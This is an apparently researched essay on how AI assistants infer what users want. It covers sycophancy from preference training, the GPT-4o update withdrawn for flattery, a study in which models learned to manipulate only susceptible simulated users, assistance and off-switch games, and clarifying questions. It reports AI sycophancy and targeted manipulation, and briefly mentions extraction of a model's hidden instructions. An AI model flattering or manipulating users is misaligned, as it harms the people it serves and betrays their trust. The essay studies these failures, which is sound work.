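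$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)} \times e^{\,[r(x,a)-r(x,b)]/\beta}$$

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the last factor is $1.5^{10}$, so full optimisation multiplies the odds of flattery by about 58. The table shows the result if the original model gave the flattering answer one time in ten and these are the only two answers.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Odds of flattery multiply by | Share of flattering answers afterwards |
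|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.7% |

A slight preference among raters can therefore become a nearly fixed habit in the assistant. These percentages aren't forecasts for any product, because real training stops short of full optimisation and developers combine several kinds of reward.

The reward model relies on the same revealed-preference assumption, this time about raters instead of viewers or shoppers. A rater who reads quickly may pick the warm answer without noticing that the budget leaves out rent. If the raters had checked the budget first, and 70% had then preferred the frank answer, the same procedure would have *divided* the odds of flattery by about 4,800. Optimisation amplifies any lean in the comparisons, so the result depends heavily on how carefully people make them.

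A single score also hides differences between raters. A 60–40 split in favor of praise may mean that every rater was nearly indifferent, or that 60% love praise and 40% hate it. The reward is the same in both cases, so in the second the assistant learns to give praise that a large minority hates.

### Approval as the target

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI later admitted that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

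In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. The Decoder (2025) reported that immediate "thumbs up" ratings had counted for too much in training. OpenAI had added those ratings as an extra reward, which weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it released the update anyway.

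A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer when she read it, not what she thought of it a month later, after she had signed the lease on the café. OpenAI conceded that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Rewarding long-term satisfaction instead may give a system that plans ahead a reason to change what the user approves of, as Carroll and colleagues showed with Alice and her fast food.

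The flattery may not have come entirely from training. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the private instructions OpenAI gave the model before and after the withdrawal, and had found changes that could explain some of the flattery (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's remedies covered both its training and those instructions. Whatever the cause, the model behaved in a way the company had explicitly ruled out. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune that the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, had a section against sycophancy.

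GPT-4o flattered almost everyone, so people noticed within days. A model that flattered only some users would be harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training could produce such a model. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy and advice about risky habits. The models learned to manipulate users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users would reward manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with the rest.

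This is mathematically possible because preference training optimises the answer to each request $x$ separately, and $x$ includes everything the user has said so far. An answer that most people would dislike can become the usual answer to the few who show that they would welcome it, and averages would barely change. If a company checked 50 random conversations from such a model, it would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward manipulation. But it shows that training on approval can produce an accurate user model that works against the user. The model became more accurate but less loyal, in the terms used earlier for travel assistants and fraudsters.

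People seem to reward flattery that harms them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In the experiments that followed, some participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version came away surer that they had been right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and preferred it.

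A participant who rated that conversation would probably have given it a thumbs-up, so the assistant would have scored well by the ordinary measures. The other person in the quarrel might have complained, but nobody asked them to rate it. This problem is harder than that of the careless rater who missed the rent, because reading more carefully wouldn't necessarily have changed the participant's mind.

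### What an assistant assumes about its user

None of this settles whether an assistant that flatters has misjudged its user or has no view of her and might simply have learned that warm words score well. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (April 2026) suggest in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* that models flatter users partly because they wrongly assume the users are looking for reassurance. Three of the team also worked on the quarrel experiments.

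Their method, Verbalized Assumptions, starts by asking the model to name its three most likely "mental models" of a user, based on the user's message, and to give each a probability. When a user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave a 50% probability that the user was annoyed by the signs, 30% that the user wanted reassurance despite suspecting they were in the wrong, and 20% that the user resented social rules.

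The researchers did this with 500 messages from each of six collections. Three contained requests for personal advice and accounts of conflicts, including posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum posts used were all from people who had. On these three collections, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions of users. For the forum posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 27% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a collection of everyday chatbot conversations, the most common phrases mainly concerned creative writing.

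Free descriptions are hard to compare, so Cheng and colleagues also had the models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine fixed questions, such as whether the user wants emotional support, wants information, or is right. When a user wrote that her boyfriend had deleted all his photos of her, GPT-4o scored her at 0.85 for wanting emotional support and 0.8 for wanting validation. When another user asked which First Lady had owned a spaniel called Millie and guessed Laura Bush, Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, scored the user at 1.0 for wanting information and 0.2 for wanting validation.

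Three people scored 90 of the messages on the same questions. The largest models agreed with these annotators at about 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models evidently pick up something about what users want, but they are often wrong, and the annotators were also guessing what users wanted.

A model could also invent an assumption because someone asked for one. Asking also affected later answers, which tended to be more sycophantic when the model had just scored the user. To avoid these problems, Cheng and colleagues examined the internal representations of two Llama models, the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. A *linear probe* estimates a particular quantity from a weighted sum of those numbers. The researchers trained probes on about 10,000 messages to predict the assumption scores, then tested them on 2,500 more. In the larger Llama,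 the probes accounted for 64% of the variation in the scores on average, and 91% for emotional support.

That is a strong result, but a probe can find information that the model never uses. The probes could predict Gemini's scores from Llama's internal numbers, which suggests that they may partly be detecting how emotional a message sounds. In the first of two further checks, Cheng and colleagues added an instruction to 300 messages to assume either that the user wanted a certain thing, such as emotional support, or that she did not. The readings of nearly all the probes shifted in the expected direction, although the user's own words were the same.

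The second check was to change the assumption and see whether the answer changed. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's internal state and $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction that a probe has found, steering replaces $\mathbf{h}$ with

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. Another language model graded the answers for validating the user's feelings, hedging, and accepting doubtful premises.

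When the researchers strengthened a model's assumptions about the user, such as that the user wanted emotional support or was right, the model generally validated and hedged more. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made the models validate less and challenge the user's premises slightly more. Unexpectedly, models steered to treat the user as wanting objectivity hedged more, perhaps because they equated objectivity with not taking a position.

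Steering also did little to reduce plain factual errors. If a model hasn't learned that a belief about cancer is false, changing its assumptions about the patient won't enable it to correct that belief.

The team compared steering the model's assumptions about its user with a cruder method, steering against sycophancy itself. Both reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but the cruder method cut a measure of answer quality by more than half, while steering the assumptions cut it by at most about 10% within the range tested. The quality scores came from a reward model, which may score flattery highly, as raters do, so some of the measured loss in quality may only be lost flattery. Even allowing for that, the difference is large, and it supports the idea that a model's assumptions about its user are one cause of how it answers.

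An assumption can influence an answer and still be correct. To find out whether the models' assumptions were correct, Cheng and colleagues asked crowdworkers about two sets of messages, 50 of the forum posts and 48 that the researchers had written to seek validation without saying so. One group said what kind of support the writer wanted, as if the writer were asking other people. Another group imagined asking an AI the same question and said what they would mainly expect from it.

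| Messages | Comfort or encouragement, human asked | Comfort or encouragement, AI asked |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts about behaviour | 68% | 54% |
| Messages that seek validation indirectly | 94% | 58% |

The models' average scores for validation-seeking were above 0.72. The researchers interpret this to mean that models have learned from conversations between humans and treat a question to a chatbot like a question to a friend. If so, the models have a user model in the full sense, and it can be wrong.

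It is less clear how mistaken the assumption is that users want reassurance. Even with an AI, more than half of the responses named comfort or encouragement, so an assistant that assumed people wanted reassurance would have been right more often than not. The two groups also answered slightly different questions, one about what the asker wanted and the other about what the respondent would expect, and Cheng and colleagues accept that people's expectations may not match their preferences. The study also doesn't show where the assumption comes from. All the models had already been trained as assistants, so they could have learned it from raters who reward warmth just as well as from human conversation.

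A more accurate user model would remove the flattery that comes from misjudging people, but it would leave the flattery they want. For example, the assistant might correctly infer that the forum user wants to hear that he did nothing wrong, even though he did and his sister is still waiting for an apology.

### Does it help to know the user better?

If an assistant misjudges users because it knows nothing about them, remembering past conversations should help. The Decoder's report on the GPT-4o withdrawal mentioned that OpenAI was exploring new ways to personalise its systems. By 2026, researchers were testing whether personalisation reduces or increases sycophancy.

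*Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models were more sycophantic when they used a memory system than when they read the earlier conversation in full. A memory system picks out facts from old conversations and stores them as notes. The researchers tested three memory systems and five models, and found that extracting the notes caused a substantial part of the increase.

For example, a user might complain about her sister in March, and the assistant might reply that the sister may have a point. The memory system keeps the note "has a difficult sister" but drops the reply. When the user asks in June whether she was unfair to her sister, the assistant starts from her side of the story. The fixes that worked are consistent with this explanation. Sycophancy fell when the researchers kept the assistant's turns in the memory, and also when they stored a summary of the conversation. Neither fix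 made the models worse on other tests.

Kelley and Riedl (2026) found more mixed results across nine leading models in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. Giving a model information about the user's personality, preferences or past conversations generally made it more validating and deferential in tone. As an adviser, a personalised model also challenged the user's presuppositions more, but as a social peer it gave up its position significantly more often when the user pushed back.

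These findings are compatible because *Recalling Too Well* compares two ways of remembering a user, while Kelley and Riedl compare knowing something about a user with knowing nothing. Together they suggest that the effect of memory depends on what the assistant keeps and what job it is doing. Kelley and Riedl's finding about advisers is more encouraging, since someone who knows a friend well can be blunter with her than a stranger could. But a model can be both warm and independent, so a user can't tell from its tone whether its advice is independent.

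Memory also creates new ways to be sycophantic. *OP-Bench* (2026) divides sycophancy into agreeing with a user's factual errors, endorsing her exaggerated value judgments, and confirming a memory the assistant doesn't have. For example, a user might say, "As I told you last month, my doctor said I could stop taking these", when she never told the assistant that. If the assistant confirms this, her mistake looks like something it has on record.

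When a profile of the user makes a model more sycophantic, the increase may have little to do with the profile's content. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test for this. A model answers the same question with no information about the user, with a one-paragraph description of her, and with a description of someone as unlike her as possible. If the wrong description raises agreement as much as the right one, the model is responding to the presence of a profile, and making the profile more or less accurate wouldn't fix the problem.

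### What developers ask for

Developers have tried to write down what an assistant should do instead of pleasing people. Training may not produce the behavior these documents describe, but they show how far each company wants its models to act on guesses about a user's interests.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to attend to a person's immediate wishes, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally, as well as the deeper goals behind them and the unstated standards an answer should meet. Claude must also respect the user's right to make decisions within her own life, and give weight to her long-term wellbeing. The constitution accepts reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. But the case is different if she has said that she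 wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

Under this last clause, an interest that Claude infers can count significantly against what the user requests. The constitution limits this elsewhere. If a user wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should generally lean towards respecting her autonomy.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that its models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions can't cover every situation. The new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the other four values as harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A new subsection explains how conversations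 and memories should inform a model's view of what people want.

OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the conflict between users' wishes and their interests. Passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticise a model that follows only the literal words or aims for immediate approval, because it fails people in cases they didn't foresee. They also criticise a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, for "risking paternalism or worse". In the Spec's example, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model can say so and help her think, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

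So under OpenAI's Spec, an inferred interest can justify a warning or a question, but it can't replace the user's answer. If a student wants her homework done, an assistant following the Spec could point out that she won't learn much this way, and would then presumably write the essay if she still wanted it. Claude would have more reason to offer to teach her instead, especially if she had said that she wanted to master the subject.

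Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, addresses a different concern. The 37-page document aims to keep people in meaningful control of very powerful AI, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. THE Journal (September 2026) adds in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model that followed the draft could hardly justify breaking a rule by predicting that its user would later approve. These provisions limit how a model may act on a guess about someone's interests, but they offer little help in working out what those interests are.

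The charge of paternalism applies most directly to Anthropic's approach. An assistant that withholds code because it has inferred that the user ought to learn is acting on its own view of what is good for her, when she may just have a deadline. In March 2026, OpenAI made the related argument that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

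Defenders reply that an assistant also takes a side when it follows the latest instruction. If a user said on Monday that she wanted to learn to program and asks on Thursday for finished code, the assistant has to give one request more weight. Following Thursday's is simple and predictable, but it favours what she wants at the moment. I find this reply most convincing when the user has stated the earlier wish, and much less so when the assistant has only inferred it, because an assistant that misjudges what people want from a conversation will also misjudge what they would endorse on reflection.

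The angry email is an easy case because warning the user and leaving the decision to her avoids most of this. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have such obvious answers that a model can learn little from them about hard cases. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully follow the new Spec and that it is looking for training methods that would help. This is difficult partly because a rater who compares two answers for a minute gives the kind of immediate approval that models should not aim for under the Spec.

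Cheng and colleagues suggest letting users see what the assistant assumes about them, perhaps on a dashboard that updates during the conversation and that users can correct. A user who saw "wants reassurance: 0.8" next to her question about the café could lower the score before reading the answer. Some people would find that useful and others insulting, and the researchers say that how users would react remains an open question.

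## Can a system learn a user's goals by watching and asking?

With a dashboard of assumptions, the user has to notice for herself when the assistant has misjudged her. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a machine whose design gives it a reason to find such mistakes itself. Horvitz's rule takes the value of each outcome as given, but this machine has to learn those values from the user.

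### A hidden goal and a shared reward

Researchers now call this model an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same surroundings, and after each step both receive the same reward:

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions, and $\theta$ is the human's goal, which doesn't change. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these probabilities as it watches her. Because both receive the same reward, the robot gains nothing from work that only looks good to her.

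An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, also infers a person's reward from her behaviour, but it assumes that she acts as she would if no machine were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this assumption rules out teaching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches a robot less than someone who stops to show it where the spare coffee is. In an assistance game she has a reason to stop, because the robot's later work also counts towards her reward.

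In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. She makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she likes staples very slightly more.

| She makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
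| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If she were alone, she would make two staples, but the robot would interpret that as a strong preference for staples. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is the better choice whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). So people who know that a system is learning from them may choose differently, and a system that ignores this will misinterpret their choices.

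Not knowing the goal also gives the robot a reason to defer. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or propose the plan and let the human stop it. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it would cost her 10. Carrying it out is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot proposes the plan and she judges it correctly, she will allow it only when it is good, which is worth 6. If $U$ is the plan's value to her, deferring beats the better of the other two options by

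$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

The first term is the good she lets through and the second is the harm she prevents. In the example these are 6 and 4, so deferring gains 4. The gain disappears only when the robot is certain whether the plan is good.

All this depends on her judging well. When the stakes are equal, as here, a robot that is 60% sure of its plan should let her decide as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time, but one that is 95% sure should do so only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But a robot that was wrongly 95% sure could treat an adult the same way. In their model, the robot can defer to someone who errs more often than this arithmetic allows, because the human makes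 fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The game also leaves out the downside of interrupting her.

### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, based on the video game Minecraft. The human has to build a particular house out of blocks, and the assistant can't see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose a point for each wrong one.

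A standard learning algorithm failed at this because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting from acting. Their network predicts what the finished house will look like and what the human will do next, and during training a search procedure uses both predictions to choose the assistant's moves.

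They compared the result with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, much as companies first train chatbots on example answers. They tested the two assistants with a simulated player and then with 16 people, each of whom built the same house alone and with each kind of help.

| Assistant | Simulated player's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness, rated by people (1–5) |
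|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitates an expert | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If the assistant had placed several wrong blocks and the player broke one or two, it broke the others.

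This is good evidence that a machine can work out a large and detailed goal by watching. But every participant had a finished design to copy, whereas someone building her own house might change her mind about the roof once she saw the walls.

The assistant also relied on a model of how people build. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight such models. The two that assumed players act almost optimally were the worst at predicting real players, and the assistants trained with them helped least.

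### One choice, three explanations

We can't infer what a person wants from her behaviour without some model of how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* by splitting a person into a set of values and a way of turning those values into choices. If a woman can have tea or coffee and always takes tea, she may prefer tea, or she may prefer coffee and consistently choose what she likes less.

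| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How she chooses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational | 1 | 0 | Takes what she values most | Tea |
| She is perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes what she values least | Tea |
| She has no goal | 0 | 0 | Takes tea regardless | Tea |

A helpful robot should bring her tea if the first explanation is true and coffee if the second is. If she has no goal, it doesn't matter which it brings. Watching her for another year would not help, because the proof applies even to a machine that can predict her perfectly in every situation. Asking her doesn't settle it either, because if she says she likes tea, the perverse explanation counts her answer as one more act against her wishes.

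Preferring simpler explanations can't rule out the perverse one, because the perverse explanation only adds two minus signs to the rational one. A realistic account of a person would be far more complicated than any of the three, because it would need to include all her biases and how strongly each one affects her.

Nobody believes the perverse explanation. People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Engineers could build similar assumptions into a machine.

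These assumptions may not have to be perfect. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that under certain conditions

$$E\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where $\theta^*$ is the person's true goal, $\tilde\theta$ is the machine's estimate, and $D$ measures how far the machine's model of her behaviour is from her real behaviour. The constant $c$ depends on how sharply her choices reflect her goal. If engineers halve the error in the model, they halve the upper limit on the squared error in the goal. The main condition is, roughly, that valuing something more never makes a person less likely to choose it. Without it, Hong and colleagues could construct tiny biases that led to very large mistakes, though they consider such cases unlikely in practice. They also assume that a single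 goal fits the data best, which sets Armstrong and Mindermann's problem aside instead of solving it.

What a machine learns by watching someone depends on its assumptions about how rational she is and what options she had. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a machine with a correct model of someone's irrationality can learn more about her goal than it could from a rational person, because her mistakes carry information too. If it wrongly assumes that she is rational, it can form a worse estimate than if it had never watched her. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines mistakes about the options a person had. If a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap ones, a robot that assumes she saw both may infer that she likes paying more. In the most extreme case, this kind of mistake leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person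 wants.

A machine can also learn people's biases from data. In the simulations in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), this mostly worked better than assuming a fixed model, although assuming perfect rationality sometimes did better when the simulated person made no random errors. Economists have looked for assumptions that would identify a person's rewards exactly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions one from van der Laan and colleagues, which requires the analyst to already know a way of behaving that would bring the person zero reward on average in every situation.

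A company can learn useful things about its users despite the identifiability problem. But when it infers their preferences from data, it is deciding, perhaps without noticing, which of their choices count as mistakes.

### Training assistants to ask

An *underspecified request* leaves out details that an assistant needs to produce a good result. The assistant has to guess them or ask, and ordinary training favours guessing. Raters usually compare single answers, so, as Laidlaw and colleagues note, an assistant has little incentive to ask a question that would lead to a better answer later.

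STaR-GATE (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to ask better questions by having it talk to another model that plays a user with a detailed background. The first model has to ask about that background. A third model, which is given the background, writes an ideal answer to the user's request. A question counts as good if the replies make the first model more likely to produce that ideal answer. STaR-GATE then trains the model on its best questions and repeats the process. After two rounds, its answers beat those of the original model on 72% of tasks.

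CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each reply by having a simulated user continue the conversation from that point. A reply scores highly if these conversations tend to end well without taking too long. In a study with 201 people, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%, which suggests that asking a question can save more time than it takes.

Both methods resemble assistance games in which a simulated user has the hidden goal. In *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) tested the two trained models on 11 requests about writing, personal advice, mathematics and coding, with and without background on the user. The models tended to fail in opposite ways.

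CollabLLM often answered too soon. One student wanted help with the eigenvalues of a matrix and explained which two ideas confused her. CollabLLM worked through the whole calculation without addressing either idea. In three cases, a student asked for study advice. CollabLLM asked questions when it had no other information about her, but when it was also told that she was depressed, it gave general study tips instead.

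STaR-GATE often asked too much. For example, when a schoolchild's program printed the wrong number, STaR-GATE asked which parts of the code the child found most interesting.

Jo and colleagues designed the cases to expose such failures and judged the answers themselves, so the test can't show how common the failures are or how real users would react. Some of their verdicts are also debatable. CollabLLM found the bug in the child's program and explained the code step by step, but Jo and colleagues would have preferred it to ask what output the child expected. A child who wanted the program to work might prefer CollabLLM's answer.

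The researchers suggest that an assistant should choose between answering and asking so as to minimise

$$E[M] + \lambda C$$

where $M$ is the harm from an answer that doesn't fit the user, $C$ is the cost of gathering more information, such as her impatience, and $\lambda$ is the weight the developer puts on that cost. Suppose that answering now would do an expected harm of 4, while asking first would reduce this to 1 at a cost of 2. With $\lambda = 1$ the assistant should ask, since 1 + 2 is less than 4. With $\lambda = 2$ it should answer. Horvitz's thresholds already allow for the cost of a question, but $M$ also covers harm that the user discovers only later. Jo and colleagues don't know the right value of $\lambda$, and they suspect that it differs between people.

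### Goals that don't exist yet

A clarifying question helps only if the user has an answer. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, questioned whether people have the kind of plan that a machine could uncover. She had studied people using a photocopier with a built-in help system. The system compared their actions with a plan its designers had written, and when people did something the designers hadn't foreseen, it could keep giving instructions that no longer applied.

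Suchman argued that a plan is a resource for action and does not determine it. A canoeist about to go through rapids may plan to keep left and pass between two rocks. The plan helps her start from a good position, but once she is in the rapids she responds to the current. An observer who knew her whole plan could not work out her next stroke from it, because she has not decided on that stroke yet.

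The canoeist arguably has a firm goal all along, which is to get down the river safely. A system can revise its estimates as she goes, as the Minecraft assistant did when players broke its blocks. This approach makes sense when the larger goal is settled, but someone writing an essay or choosing a career is often still working out what that goal is.

A user may also have settled tastes that she is still discovering. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who explores several genres before finding that she likes thrillers most. Suppose her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. In the simplest version of the paper's model, a system that recommends whatever she chose last will do almost as well as she does. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much she likes each genre, because once she watches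 only thrillers, her choices no longer show whether she finds comedies slightly worse or unbearable. If she kept choosing other genres now and then, at rates that reflected how much she liked them, the system could learn this too.

This research assumes that the viewer has a true preference to discover. Psychologists who study *constructed preferences* have found that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects what they prefer. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. Many chose the bet with a high chance of a small win, but put a higher price on the one with a small chance of a large win.

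Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for ordinary goods. Yet nearly everyone in the original experiments would pay more for the better of two wines. A system that learned from such prices would infer orderly preferences, with no sign that the amounts depended partly on an irrelevant number.

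These effects don't show that people construct all their preferences. A woman who has eaten pad thai every Friday for two years already likes it before her delivery app asks. Construction probably matters most in unfamiliar and complicated decisions, where a system also has the least history to learn from.

### Finishing the work before the user has started

Jo and colleagues trace the failures of both trained models to this problem. Their title refers to the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and falls asleep while it floods the room. They are concerned with users who phrase a half-formed idea as an instruction. Such a user may be using the conversation to work out what she wants, whereas researchers who train assistants to ask questions usually assume that she already knows and has left some of it out.

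They describe three failures. In *premature execution*, the assistant carries out a request before the user has worked out her aim, such as by writing a whole essay when she has only a topic. In *false satisfaction*, the result pleases her at the time but doesn't serve her longer-term goals. In *anchoring*, an early draft shapes her later thinking, so she never considers an argument she might have liked better.

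Jo and colleagues propose a measure for each. For premature execution, they add up over the turns of a conversation

$$e_t\,(1-c_t)\,B_t$$

where $e_t$ is how firmly the assistant commits itself to one result, $c_t$ is how clear the user is about her aim, and $B_t$ is how much revision she has to do afterwards. The first two run from 0 to 1. If an assistant writes a full essay for a user who is 20% clear and then spends 30 minutes revising it, the score is 1 × 0.8 × 30 = 24. If she is 90% clear and revises for 10 minutes, the score is 1.

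But a user who accepts the essay without changing a word scores zero, even if she had no idea what she wanted to say. The measure of anchoring should identify her, since it compares the final text with the assistant's early suggestions. But it would also give a high score to a user whose first draft was already right. To tell these two users apart, researchers would have to ask them again later, as the measure of false satisfaction requires. Jo and colleagues note that such data are rare.

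One proposal is that an assistant should match its help to the user's stage of thought. It would identify the kind of task, estimate how far the user has got, and choose its response accordingly. If she were writing an essay, it might ask about her main ideas early on and write a draft once she had an outline. The interface would show her the assistant's estimate of her stage and let her go back to an earlier one.

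Nobody has yet shown that a system can learn users' goals by watching and asking at scale. Its estimates of those goals could easily be wrong, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a request to solve a maths problem may come from a student who needs to learn the method or from an engineer who needs only the result.

A quick draft can also be useful, because some writers find out what they think by reading a bad version and disagreeing with it. An assistant can produce a draft in seconds and the user can throw it away, so withholding it until she has an outline might slow her thinking. Jo and colleagues accept that people tend to prefer fast answers and that overriding this preference could be paternalistic. An assistant could perhaps offer two short openings that argue opposite positions, which would give her something to react to without choosing a position for her. Researchers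 would need an experiment to find out whether that reduces anchoring.

### Gaps that nobody has noticed

Sometimes neither the user nor the system has thought of what matters most. Kaur, Lyu and Shah argue in *Knowing Isn't Understanding* that systems which anticipate people's needs work within a closed set of goals. They extrapolate from past evidence and choose among possibilities they already represent. More data helps such a system choose the right moment and the right item, but it doesn't add new goals to the set.

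Better estimates of uncertainty don't solve this, because a system can be rightly confident about every question it considers and still miss the important one. Suppose the woman who plans to open a café asks which coffee machine to buy. The assistant may know her budget and taste perfectly, but neither of them may have thought to check whether the building's wiring can power the machine.

Kaur, Lyu and Shah surveyed six kinds of system, from recommenders to agents that plan and use tools. Most could deal only with what the user knows or knows she doesn't know. Some conversational systems could also bring out things she knows but hasn't put into words. Only systems in which the user and machine clarify a task together were rated even partly able to uncover what neither has considered.

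A modern language model doesn't choose from a fixed list. It has learned from many accounts of people opening cafés, so it can mention the wiring even without any sign that this user has a problem with it. But it could also mention insurance, allergens, noise and many other things, and most of them would waste her time. Kaur, Lyu and Shah want an assistant to limit how forcefully it intervenes when its understanding is weak. Such an assistant could give her a one-line reminder about the wiring, but not cancel her order for the machine. They offer principles rather than a working system, so it is hard to say how much better an assistant that followed them would be.

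In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) tested a more limited way of widening the set. They interviewed 12 daily users of Chinese content apps, all of whom found their feeds repetitive. Nine wanted something different but couldn't say what. One described opening the search bar and staring at it.

The RED-REC system offers help after the user has scrolled past about 20 posts. If she accepts, it describes her feed, for example as 75% food and fashion, and may add that she tends to pause on travel posts. She can then click on a suggestion, such as more travel or something completely new, and answer at most one further question. The system gradually mixes new posts into her feed.

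In a laboratory study with 28 people, RED-REC users explored an average of 7.4 content categories, compared with 4.1 for those who had to start a chat themselves. The median RED-REC user typed nothing, while the median chat user typed 73 characters. So people who can't answer an open question may still be able to choose from a few concrete options.

A system designed to push people towards new categories will score well on the number of categories, but that count doesn't show whether anyone found a lasting interest. The travel suggestion also came from the user's past behaviour, which is the limit that Kaur, Lyu and Shah describe. "Something completely new" goes further, but only because the user asks the system to stop predicting her.

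### Preferences or standards?

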